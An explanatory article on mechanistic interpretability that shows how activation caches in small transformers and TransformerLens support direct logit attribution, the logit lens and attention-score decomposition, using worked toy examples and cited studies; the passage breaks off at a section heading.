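# Using activation caches to find the components that carry task information in small transformers

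## What is in an activation cache?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or single symbols) and produces, at every position in the sequence, a score for each token in its vocabulary. To produce these scores, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. An activation cache is a record of these values for one run of the model, each labeled with its layer, component and token position.

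Caches are a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the algorithm inside a trained network. The network's weights are the same for every input, while the cache stores the intermediate values computed for one particular input. A researcher can compare these values, number by number, with the cache from a slightly different input. This is easiest to follow in small transformers with simple tasks, such as deciding whether brackets balance or adding two numbers modulo a prime.

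### One forward pass

The example here is an invented model with two layers and two attention heads in each layer. Its input is a string of six brackets, such as (()()). The four tokens in its vocabulary are the two brackets and the answers "balanced" and "unbalanced". The model represents each position by a vector of 16 numbers (the model's width), each head works with vectors of 8 numbers, and each layer has 64 neurons.

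The model first looks up a learned vector for the token at each position and another for the position itself, and adds the two. For token $t_i$ at position $i$:

$$x_i = E[t_i] + P[i]$$

This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position. Every component adds its output to this vector, and later components receive information from earlier ones only through it.

The layer normalises a copy of the stream for the heads to read, leaving the stream itself unchanged. At each position, it subtracts the mean of the 16 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and biases. The cache stores the divisor as the "scale", with one number per position.

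An attention head moves information from one position to another. Three learned matrices turn the normalised vector at each position into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In a model of the GPT type, position $i$ can draw only on itself and on earlier positions $j$, and the head computes a score for each of them. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, the attention pattern:

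$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{8}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad r_i = z_i W_O$$

The vector $z_i$ is the weighted average of the values. The output matrix $W_O$ maps the 8 numbers in $z_i$ back to the 16 of the stream, which gives the head's output $r_i$. The layer sums the outputs of its two heads, adds a bias and adds the total to the stream. A tutorial from January 2023, *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, recomputes a cached score from the cached query and key, and a cached $z$ from the pattern and the values. Readers new to caches can repeat both calculations to check that they have the axes in the right order.

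The second half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. After another normalisation, each of the 64 neurons computes a weighted sum of the 16 numbers, applies a non-linear function and multiplies its own fixed vector by the result. The MLP output is the sum of the 64 scaled vectors and a bias, and the model adds this to the stream too.

The second layer repeats these steps with its own weights. After a final normalisation, a matrix called the unembedding turns 16 numbers into four scores, the logits. The experimenter reads the answer at the sixth position because it is the only one where the model has access to all six brackets.

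The names and axes below follow TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, the reference page for the most widely documented implementation of such a cache.

| Quantity | Name | Axes | Size in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | `embed`, `pos_embed` | batch, position, width | 1 × 6 × 16 | add to the stream |
| Stream entering a layer | `resid_pre` | batch, position, width | 1 × 6 × 16 | running total |
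| Normalisation scale | `scale` | batch, position, 1 | 1 × 6 × 1 | steers |
| Normalised stream | `normalized` | batch, position, width | 1 × 6 × 16 | input to heads or neurons |
| Queries and keys | `q`, `k` | batch, position, head, head width | 1 × 6 × 2 × 8 | steer |
| Values | `v` | batch, position, head, head width | 1 × 6 × 2 × 8 | content to be moved |
| Scores and pattern | `attn_scores`, `pattern` | batch, head, query position, key position | 1 × 2 × 6 × 6 | steer |
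| Weighted values | `z` | batch, position, head, head width | 1 × 6 × 2 × 8 | content after the move |
| Head output | `result` | batch, position, head, width | 1 × 6 × 2 × 16 | adds to the stream |
| Attention output | `attn_out` | batch, position, width | 1 × 6 × 16 | sum of the heads and a bias |
| Stream between heads and MLP | `resid_mid` | batch, position, width | 1 × 6 × 16 | running total |
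| Neurons before and after the non-linear function | `pre`, `post` | batch, position, neuron | 1 × 6 × 64 | `post` sets the size of each neuron's output |
| MLP output | `mlp_out` | batch, position, width | 1 × 6 × 16 | adds to the stream |
| Stream leaving a layer | `resid_post` | batch, position, width | 1 × 6 × 16 | running total |

The batch axis counts the inputs in one run, here a single string.

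### Quantities that add and quantities that steer

At each position the final stream is a plain sum. With $r^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m^l$ for the output of that layer's MLP and $b$ for the attention biases:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = E[t_i] + P[i] + \sum_l \Big(\sum_h r_i^{l,h} + m_i^l\Big) + b$$

Because the equality is exact, any linear function of the stream splits without remainder into one part per component, as TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* points out. Direct logit attribution (the part of a logit that comes straight from one component's output) relies on this. In the example, a coarse split gives six vectors per position, for the two embeddings, two attention layers and two MLPs. A finer split into single heads and neurons gives 2 vectors for the embeddings, 4 for the heads, 128 for the neurons and one for the biases.

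Queries, keys, scores, patterns and scales determine how much other activations contribute to the sum, but are not themselves terms in it. An attention weight of 0.9 means that a head takes nine tenths of its average from one position, but it doesn't show what the value vector there contains. If that vector is short, or if $W_O$ maps it close to zero, the head writes almost nothing from that position despite the high weight. Normalization divides every term at a position by the same scale, so one component with a very long output shrinks the share of all the others in what the next component reads. This division is also the only non-linear step between the final stream and the logits, so holding the scale at its cached value makes that path linear.

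The running totals are a trap for beginners: `resid_post` already contains `mlp_out`, and a sum over both counts the MLP twice.

Array axes cause even more trouble. TransformerLens's developers call tracking indexes and dimensions the biggest source of bugs in the code, and an example on the same page contains such a bug. The example measures how much the two embeddings and eight attention layers of a tiny language model contribute to the score for "road" after the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The result is an array of 10 components × 1 input × 7 positions. The code finds the largest of the 70 numbers and uses its index to pick from the list of ten component names. The index is 5, counting from zero, so the code picks attention layer 3. But entries 0 to 6 of the flattened array all belong to the token embedding, at successive positions, so the largest contribution actually comes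 from the token embedding of "cross".

### One call to TransformerLens

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library that Neel Nanda created in 2022. It puts a hook at each point of interest in a model, that is, a slot where the library can call a function on the current activation. The method `run_with_cache` fills the slots with functions that copy the activation and file it under a label, runs the model once and then takes the functions out again. The call has one line:

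`logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)`

For the example model, `logits` is an array of 1 × 6 × 4 numbers. The cache behaves like a dictionary, in which `cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]` returns both attention patterns of layer 0. In the library's older model class, `HookedTransformer`, each layer with an MLP contributes 17 entries:

- the stream at three points
- a scale and a normalised stream from each of two normalisations
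- the six attention quantities `q`, `k`, `v`, `attn_scores`, `pattern` and `z`
- the attention output
- `pre`, `post` and the MLP output

The two layers contribute 34 entries. The two embeddings and the final normalisation's scale and normalised stream bring the total to 38. Together, these entries hold 4,254 numbers for one string of six brackets. The number of heads does not affect the number of entries, because heads are an axis inside the arrays. The cache leaves out the outputs of individual heads by default. Turning on `use_attn_result` includes them, which adds one entry per layer.

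In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced the library's new version on April 17. Earlier versions reimplemented every supported model inside `HookedTransformer`. Its replacement, `TransformerBridge`, wraps the original implementation from the model repository Hugging Face and covered 48 architectures at release. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the developers have deprecated `HookedTransformer` and plan to remove it in the next major version, though it keeps working throughout the 3.x series.

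`run_with_cache` is called the same way in the new system, but the contents of the cache differ. The stream entering layer 0 is now named `blocks.0.hook_in`, and the old name, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, is an alias. The TransformerLens source code stores activations under aliases as well as main names, so the same array can appear twice and the count of 38 no longer holds. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both the attention output and the stream after attention, which are different vectors. Subtracting `resid_pre` from the stream that enters the second normalisation gives the attention output, which can be compared with `attn.hook_out` to determine which of the two the cache contains.

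Two correct caches of the same model on the same input may also contain different values. By default, `HookedTransformer` changed a model's weights on loading by merging the learned part of each normalisation into the next matrix and centring the vectors that components write. These changes preserve the model's predictions but alter its activations. The bridge leaves the weights alone unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, as the TransformerLens migration guide explains. The bridge also has a function, `boot_native`, for the kind of model in the example. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, it builds a small model with random weights from a configuration, ready for training. According to a comment in the June 2026 source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the cache's helper methods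 are only for models with the old class's internal structure. Bridge users still have the plain dictionary, and with two layers, the sums are short enough to write by hand.

### Why small models and simple algorithms

In a task such as bracket matching, the researcher knows the correct answer for every input, whereas nobody can define the right continuation of an ordinary English sentence as precisely. The researcher also knows which intermediate variables a sensible algorithm might compute, such as the nesting depth after each bracket, and can calculate their true values to compare with the cache.

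Researchers can often run the model on every possible input. For example, six brackets can form 64 strings, and the caches for all of them hold about 272,000 numbers, or roughly a megabyte. Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. Researchers who run every input don't have to assume that their examples are typical. But 40 brackets can form more than a trillion strings, so researchers have to sample them.

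Five of the 64 strings are balanced. A model could identify them by tracking the depth and checking that it never falls below zero and ends at zero, by cancelling adjacent matching pairs until nothing remains, or by memorising all five. These algorithms compute the same function, so checking the model's answers on all 64 strings cannot show which one it uses.

A perfect score also isn't evidence that training shaped any particular head or neuron. *Algorithmic capabilities of random transformers* (2024) trained only the embedding layers of transformers and left the rest at their random starting weights. The models still learned modular arithmetic and parenthesis balancing.

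Small models can also be hard to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model down to the part that performs a given hand-made task. They found that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable.

### Writing, decoding and use

The cache and the weights give a component's exact output at every position, and the unembedding shows what that output adds directly to each logit. Even in a two-layer model, this direct contribution can leave out effects that pass through later components. In the 2023 tutorial, a head in layer 0 appears to write a person's first name into the position of the surname, and a head in layer 1 uses that information to find the surname and copy it to the end of the sentence. The prediction at the end depends on the layer-0 head's output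 at the surname, even though that output adds nothing directly to the prediction.

A variable is decodable from an activation if someone can predict it from the activation, whether or not the model uses it. The simplest decoder is the model's own unembedding, applied to the residual stream before the last layer finishes. In the chicken example, TransformerLens lists 4,442 tokens that score higher than "road" at the input to the first layer, 78 at the input to layer 6, 387 at the input to layer 7 and 6 at the end. More often, researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the variable.

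Decodability comes cheaply, because every number in the cache is a function of the input and many of them retain a good deal of it. Suppose a head in the bracket model has an almost uniform attention pattern, as a head with small random weights would. Leaving position embeddings aside, its weighted average at the last position, for a string with $a$ opening brackets, is

$$z = \frac{a\,v_{(} + (6-a)\,v_{)}}{6} = v_{)} + \frac{a}{6}\left(v_{(} - v_{)}\right)$$

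A linear fit recovers $a$ from this vector as long as the two value vectors differ. The number of opening brackets can therefore be decoded even in a model that has learned nothing, so being able to decode it does not make that head a bracket counter.

A model uses a variable if changing the variable's value in the activation changes the answer as the task requires. To test this, the researcher has to intervene, typically by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the cached activation from another. *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* does this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". When the stream at "Hart" after layer 6 was replaced with the one from a run with the surname Carroll, "Carroll" moved up among the leading predictions and "Hart" fell to rank 1,920. So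 the later layers take the surname from that position.

The first name behaved differently. After layer 7, replacing the stream at any position before the last with the stream at the same position from a run with another first name no longer made a difference. The tutorial includes no probe, but one would very probably still find the name at its original position, even though the rest of the computation no longer depends on it there. The embedding of "Alex" was added to the stream at the start and stays in the sum unless a later component writes its opposite.

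## How much does each component add to the answer?

Direct logit attribution splits one of the model's scores, or the difference between two of them, into a part for each component. It needs only the cache and the weights at the end of the model, so researchers usually compute it before they change anything inside the model. It counts only what a component adds directly to the final residual stream, so it leaves out the indirect effect of the layer-0 head in the Alex Hart example, which marks the surname for a later head to find.

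Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, wrote this limit down in one line. Let $a$ be a head's output, $R(a)$ the result of the computation that follows it, and $W_U$ the unembedding. Leaving normalisation aside,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,(a + R(a)) = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

Direct logit attribution measures $W_U\,a$. The other term contains whatever later heads and neurons do with the head's output.

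### From the residual stream to a logit difference

Let $x$ be the final residual vector at the position where the experimenter reads the answer. It is the sum of the outputs $c_k$ of all the components at that position. To keep the formula short, suppose the model uses RMS normalisation, a common variant that skips the subtraction of the mean and divides $x$ by the root mean square of its $n$ entries:

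$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} x_m^2}$$

The model then multiplies each entry by a learned weight from a list $g$ and takes the dot product with each token's unembedding vector $u$. The difference between the logits of the correct answer $y$ and a wrong answer $y'$ is therefore

$$\ell_y-\ell_{y'}=\frac{x\cdot d}{s(x)}=\sum_k\frac{c_k\cdot d}{s(x)},\qquad d=g\odot(u_y-u_{y'})$$

The vector $d$ is the answer direction, and each term of the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. The scale $s(x)$ depends on all the components at once, but the researcher treats its cached value for this run as a constant, which is known as freezing the normalisation. The same method works for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, because subtracting the mean of a sum is the same as subtracting each term's own mean. Any bias after the normalisation adds a constant that belongs to no component.

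An invented model of width 2, with both learned weights equal to 1 and no biases, shows the arithmetic. The embedding writes (1, 0), head A writes (5, 2), head B writes (−2, 1) and the MLP writes (3, −2). The answer direction is (2, 1). The outputs add up to (7, 1), which has a scale of $\sqrt{(49+1)/2}=5$. The dot products with the answer direction are 2, 12, −3 and 4, so the contributions are

$$\frac{2}{5}+\frac{12}{5}-\frac{3}{5}+\frac{4}{5}=0.4+2.4-0.6+0.8=3.0$$

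A logit difference of 3.0 means the model gives the correct answer about 20 times the probability of the wrong one. Head A contributes 80 per cent of the difference, and head B reduces it.

### Layers, heads and neurons

The same sum works at any level of detail. A researcher can start with whole attention and MLP layers, which give a short, readable list, and then split the layers that stand out.

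An attention layer's contribution splits by head, and each head's contribution splits further by the position that the information came from. In the notation of the previous section, with $i$ as the answer position:

$$\frac{r_i\cdot d}{s}=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,\frac{(v_jW_O)\cdot d}{s}$$

This accounts for both the attention weight and the value vector's content, so it avoids the mistake of interpreting an attention pattern by itself.

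An MLP's contribution can be split by neuron. If $a_n$ is the cached activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is the fixed vector it multiplies, the neuron contributes $a_n(w_n\cdot d)/s$. Since $w_n\cdot d$ depends only on the weights, a researcher can compute it once for each pair of answers and reuse it for every input. Taking these dot products first also avoids storing every neuron's full output vector, which, according to the TransformerLens documentation, takes so much GPU memory that it works only for small models or short inputs.

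A finer split can reveal contributions that cancel. Suppose the MLP in the example has two active neurons, which write (4, 0) and (−1, −2). They contribute 1.6 and −0.8, but the MLP's total of 0.8 doesn't show that the second neuron cancels half of the first neuron's contribution.

In larger models, most of the contributions cancel in this way. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer language model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and split its predictions into contributions from 46,080 parts. Each part was either a neuron or an attention channel, which is one number in a head's weighted average $z$ together with its row of the output matrix. Oskin ranked the parts by their signed contributions to the predicted token and added them up, starting with the most positive. Over 115 confident predictions, the median number of parts needed to reach 90 per cent of the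 net total was 53. Measured against the total of the absolute values, the median was 23,971, because the contributions against the predicted token added up to about twenty times the net total.

Both counts are correct, and they describe the same predictions. The 53 components account for nine tenths of the net score. The other 46,027 also contribute a great deal in total, but their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A claim that a prediction depends on a certain number of components therefore means little without the total used as the denominator. The signed ranking seems more useful for choosing components to test. When Oskin removed the top 64 components by signed contribution, the predicted token's logit fell 5.5 times as far as other logits moved on average. Removing the top 64 by absolute contribution gave a ratio of 3.2, because that ranking also includes components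 that lower the token's logit.

### Which wrong answer?

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax produces. A component that raises every logit by 2 therefore raises the correct answer's logit without changing its probability. Subtracting a wrong answer's logit from the correct answer's logit removes the shared amount and leaves the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities.

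The choice of wrong answer also determines what the attribution measures. In the TransformerLens example "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", the natural comparison is between "Mary" and "John". A head that promotes both names equally gets zero, so only heads that distinguish between them receive credit. Comparing "Mary" with "the" would instead credit the components that make the model predict a name at all.

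In the invented model, the correct answer's unembedding vector is (3, 1) and the wrong answer's is (1, 0), which gives the answer direction (2, 1) used above. If we instead compare the correct answer with a second wrong answer, whose vector is (3, −1), the answer direction becomes (0, 2), and the same four cached outputs contribute 0, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.8. Head B's contribution is now positive and the MLP's is negative. The correct answer's logit is 4.4, the first wrong answer's is 1.4 and the second's is 4.0. A researcher who used only the first wrong answer would miss that the second's logit is 0.4 below the correct answer's.

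Oskin measures how removing a component changes the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. Another option is to subtract the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary, which compares the correct answer with all tokens at once. For a task with two possible answers, such as "balanced" and "unbalanced", the choice between these measures doesn't matter. It does matter for a modular adder, which has 112 wrong answers for every input, because a component that helps to reject one of them may not help to reject another.

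### Why removing a head costs less than its attribution

The attributions add up exactly to the logit difference in the run that produced the cache, but they may not predict the effect of removing a component. Subtracting head A's attribution of 2.4 from the difference of 3.0 leaves 0.6, but removing A's output and recomputing the scale gives 1.90, a fall of only 1.10.

The outputs of the other three components add up to (2, −1), and their dot product with the answer direction is still 3. But this vector is much shorter than (7, 1), so its scale is about 1.58 instead of 5. Dividing 3 by 1.58 gives 1.90. At the original scale, removing the component would lower the result by 2.4, but the smaller divisor raises it by 1.30.

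Normalisation gives every vector the same length, so only the direction of the sum affects the logit difference. In this model, the difference is $\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{5}\cdot\cos\theta$, or about $3.16\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the sum and the answer direction. The cosine is 0.95 with head A and 0.60 without it. Doing the same for each component in turn, with the outputs of the others unchanged, gives these results:

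| Component removed | Attribution | Logit difference without it | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 3.02 | −0.02 |
| Head A | 2.4 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Head B | −0.6 | 2.83 | 0.17 |
| MLP | 0.8 | 3.11 | −0.11 |

Three of the four dot products have the wrong sign. Head B's dot product with the answer direction is negative, but its output turns the sum towards that direction, so removing the head lowers the logit difference. The MLP's output turns the sum away from the answer direction, so removing the MLP raises the logit difference.

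Real models have far more components, each of which changes the scale only slightly, but this doesn't make the problem go away. For a short output $c_k$, the effect of a removal is approximately

$$\frac{c_k\cdot d}{s}-L\,\frac{c_k\cdot x}{n\,s^2}$$

where $L$ is the logit difference in the full model. The frozen normalisation keeps the term on the left and drops the one on the right. Both shrink in proportion to the component's output, so the relative error stays. For the embedding, the formula gives $0.4 - 3.0\times 7/50 = -0.02$, which matches the table.

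Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They compared each head's attribution with its true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again, as in the table. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average gap was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect. They measured effects on the logit of the correct token alone. $L$ is then the whole logit, including the part that all tokens share, so the error for a logit difference may well be smaller.

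They also removed the error by replacing the changing scale in each normalisation with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. On text filtered to resemble their training data, the resulting GPT-2 models had a prediction loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with normalisation. Attribution was exact in the altered GPT-2 small, while a control model that was only fine-tuned still showed a gap of 58 per cent. However, Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the altered model to study the original.

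The sign can also be wrong in a real model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each MLP in this model runs in parallel with the attention layer, so no component comes after the head, and only the final normalisation can respond to its removal. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes increased the logit difference even though the head had a positive direct effect.

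Attribution may rank components more reliably than it measures the size of their contributions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 small picks an end year later than the start year, checked its attributions for the most important neurons in one MLP by intervening on their direct paths to the output. The results differed in magnitude but were otherwise similar. This supports the attributions for the top-ranked neurons, though it covers only a few neurons in one task. When the later layers can also respond to an intervention, the gap between attribution and effect includes their compensation too. In Oskin's model, removing the top 4, 16 or 64 parts lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 per cent of the attributed amount.

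### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier point to show which tokens would score highest if the remaining layers added nothing. It gives a running total of the terms that attribution measures separately.

With the scale frozen at 5, the running total in the invented model is 0.4 after the embedding, 2.2 after the two heads and 3.0 after the MLP. The increases of 1.8 and 0.8 are the attributions of the attention layer and the MLP. If each intermediate vector gets its own scale instead, the readings are 2.83, 3.11 and 3.0, and the embedding alone seems to account for nearly all of the answer. This is because the embedding's output is a short vector pointing roughly in the answer direction, and normalisation stretches it. The tokens rank in the same order at each point under both conventions, provided that no bias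 comes after the normalisation, because the two sets of readings differ only by a positive factor at each point.

The chicken example in TransformerLens shows how uneven the path can be. At the last position of "Why did the chicken cross the", the rank of "road" at the input to each of the eight layers, and then at the end of the model, is as follows:

| Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | End |
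|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,442 | 382 | 982 | 1,160 | 408 | 145 | 78 | 387 | 6 |

Layer 0 greatly improves the rank of "road", and layers 1 and 2 partly undo that improvement. Layer 6 moves the word down from rank 78 to rank 387, and layer 7 moves it up to rank 6, which is seventh place because ranks start from 0.

A layer can raise the logit of "road" and still worsen its rank, if the logits of 300 other tokens rise further. A layer may also write information for a later layer to use, and the unembedding turns that into token scores too, whether or not those scores are meaningful. So although "road" makes most of its climb to its final rank in layer 7, earlier layers may have contributed to that jump.

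Reading middle layers through the unembedding can also hide real connections. Oskin compared what components write with what later components read. The correlation was −0.02 when Oskin scored the writer through the unembedding and the reader in its own layer's coordinates, but 0.28 when both were in the reader's coordinates. Oskin obtained each layer's coordinates by placing each token in many contexts and averaging the resulting inputs to that layer's MLP. This requires no training, unlike the tuned lens, an earlier method that fits a separate translation for each layer.

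### The label in the chicken example

In the attribution example on the same TransformerLens page, the largest value belongs to the token embedding at "cross" but is wrongly labeled as attention layer 3.

Correcting the label would still leave the wrong question. The scores at "cross" concern the token that follows "cross", where the right continuation is "the". To find out what supports "road" as the end of the sentence, the researcher has to select the last position first and then search over the components:

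`logit_attrs[:, 0, -1].argmax()`

The example also sets `mode="attn"`, which leaves out all eight MLPs, so even the corrected line finds only the largest contribution among the embeddings and attention layers. The contributions at the answer position, plus the biases, should add up to the model's logit or logit difference. They would not in this example, so checking the sum would reveal that components are missing.

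### Later heads that erase earlier ones

A component's output stays in the final sum, but a later component can add the opposite output. Both then receive large attributions that cancel, and a researcher who looks at only one of them will misjudge its effect on the answer.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a residual stream of width 512. They measured how much of an output $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio:

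$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means $a$ contains all of $b$, 0 means it contains none of $b$, and a negative ratio means it contains some of the opposite of $b$. In the invented model, head B has a ratio of −8/29, or about −0.28, with respect to head A. If B came in a later layer, it might be erasing part of A's output, or the two heads might write different things that happen to overlap. We can't tell which from the ratio alone.

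In GELU-4L, the output of head 2 in layer 0 stayed in the residual stream at a ratio of about 1 through layers 0 and 1. After the attention in layer 2, the median ratio over 300 text samples was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 per cent of the output. To test whether they were responding to it, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the value inputs of the layer-2 heads and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to the early head's output rather than the heads happening to write in the opposite direction.

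The attributions followed the same pattern. The early head's contribution to the difference between the model's top two tokens correlated at −0.70 with the part of the later heads' contributions that came from reading its output. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the early head's attributed contribution.

They then wrote four prompts to show how misleading this can be. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom", ahead of "top" by 1.07. By attribution, the early head contributes a clear share of that lead. But when the head received its input from 300 unrelated texts instead, its attribution barely changed. The head writes much the same vector whatever the text is about, and that vector happens to favour "bottom" over "top". Four other heads also had high attributions, but theirs changed sharply with the text,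 as one would hope.

This evidence comes from one head in one model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. Because of this case, Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over many prompts with different correct answers and backing up attribution with activation patching, both of which are easy to do in a small model. In the bracket task, a head that favours "balanced" by the same amount for every string would be immediately noticeable, because it would hurt on the unbalanced strings as much as it helped on the balanced ones.

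### From a ranking to a circuit

A simple way to choose a circuit is to take the components with the highest scores. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) tested this on a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numerical data. An encoder reads the data points, and a decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time. They looked for the heads and MLPs in the encoder that lead the decoder to write a particular operator, such as sine.

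Their scoring method, which they call direct logit attribution, differs from the dot product derived above. They replaced the output of one encoder component at a time with its average or with values from other formulas, and recorded how much the operator's logit changed. They then replaced all the components and restored them one by one, starting with the highest score. For the sine, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the circuit matched the model's performance only when almost all of them were restored. An evolutionary search that judged whole sets of components reached the same standard with 57 components. Across operators, the circuits it found still contained between 40 and 78 per cent of the encoder's components.

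The experiment therefore tests choosing a set of components from their separate scores, a step both methods share. It doesn't test the dot-product method itself, which couldn't score these components because the encoder's output reaches the logits only through the decoder. A component can score low because another does the same job, and one with a high score may be useless until the components that supply its input are restored. The size of a circuit built this way also depends on where the researcher stops adding components, and van Breda and Acar concede that their cut-off is arbitrary.

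### Following the credit backwards

Newer methods try to credit the components that direct attribution misses. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, which starts from direct logit attribution with a frozen scale and passes each component's credit back to the components that supplied its input. The procedure works on a single forward pass without training or patching.

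A head's credit first splits among the positions it attends to, in proportion to what each position added. Each position's share then splits into three equal parts. One goes to the components that built the head's query, one to those that built the key at that position, and one to those that built the value. An MLP's credit splits among its neurons, and each neuron's share goes to the components that activated it. This continues until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

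When contributions nearly cancel, dividing each one by their total gives very large shares. Suppose two components supply an input with contributions of 10 and −9. The total is 1, so their exact shares would be 1,000 and −900 per cent, and a few such steps would produce enormous numbers. UNPACK prevents this by never dividing by less than 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Here it would divide by 15.2, which gives shares of 66 and −59 per cent. These add up to only about 7 per cent, so most of the credit is lost at this step. Oskin found that contributions cancel strongly, so this limit probably applies often.

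Chen and colleagues checked the routes against a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by patching. The task is to end a sentence with the right name. If the sentence mentions Alice and Bob, and Bob then hands something over, the answer is "Alice". In the known circuit, one group of heads copies a name to the end, and a second group acts on the copying heads' queries to stop them from attending to the repeated name. When UNPACK started from the copying heads and followed the query branch, heads from the second group were among the suppliers in every case, with a median rank of 1. On the key branch, they appeared in only 48 per cent of cases, with a median rank of 10. Direct attribution cannot distinguish the query branch from the key branch, because it gives each head one number for what it writes into the final stream.

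The credit still describes what happened in one run, not what would happen if a component were missing. Components in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts in which no name was repeated. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 were among the suppliers 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layer-0 components act like a bias, making a constant contribution unrelated to the task. They could separate the two groups only because this task has a natural control, which they lacked for the greater-than task.

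## How can cached activations show information moving between components?

An attention head moves information in two steps, and the cache records both. The attention pattern shows which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these steps use separate weights, so a researcher can study each by itself, but explaining what moved and why requires studying both.

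### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's contribution to the logit difference splits by source position, as shown above, and so does everything else it writes. With $x_j$ for the normalised stream at source position $j$, and leaving biases aside, the part of the output at position $i$ that comes from $j$ is

$$r_{ij}=A_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

The length of $r_{ij}$ measures how much the head moved from $j$ to $i$, and its direction determines which later components can respond to it.

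If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a name a weight of 0.1, but their vectors $x_jW_VW_O$ have lengths 0.2 and 6, the name contributes more than three times as much (0.6 against 0.18). Real heads often behave like this because many attend mostly to the first token when no other token matches. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues plotted value-weighted patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector. Using the length of $x_jW_VW_O$ instead is slightly safer because it also accounts for $W_O$.

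An attention head's product $W_VW_O$ is the same for every input. In a one-layer model without MLPs, multiplying it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a matrix showing how much attending to each source token raises each output token's logit. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of these matrices to judge that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mainly copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. They concede that a matrix can pass this test and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

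Separating the two steps can also cause errors. A head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" can help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what it writes depends only on "keep", so it raises the logits for "mind" and "bay" in both places, which also supports "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

After the first layer, the residual stream at a position may contain information that earlier heads moved there, as well as information about the token itself. An attention pattern shows that a head attends to the position, but not which of this information it reads.

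### Splitting an attention score

To find out why a head attends to a position, we can split the score that goes into the softmax. With $d_h$ for the head width:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{x_i\,\Omega\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad \Omega=W_QW_K^{\top}$$

Both $x_i$ and $x_j$ are sums of the outputs of earlier components, once we freeze the normalisation as in direct logit attribution. Writing $o_i^a$ for the scaled output of component $a$ at position $i$ and multiplying out the two sums gives

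$$S_{ij}=\sum_a\sum_b\frac{o_i^a\,\Omega\,(o_j^b)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The score is therefore the sum of a table with one row for each component that contributes to the query and one column for each that contributes to the key. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the earlier components are 2 embeddings, 132 heads and 11 MLPs, so the table has 145 × 145 = 21,025 entries for every pair of positions, not counting the extra row and column for biases.

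A large entry doesn't necessarily affect the pattern. As with logits, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the researcher has to compare each entry with the same entry at the other source positions.

### Composition through queries, keys and values

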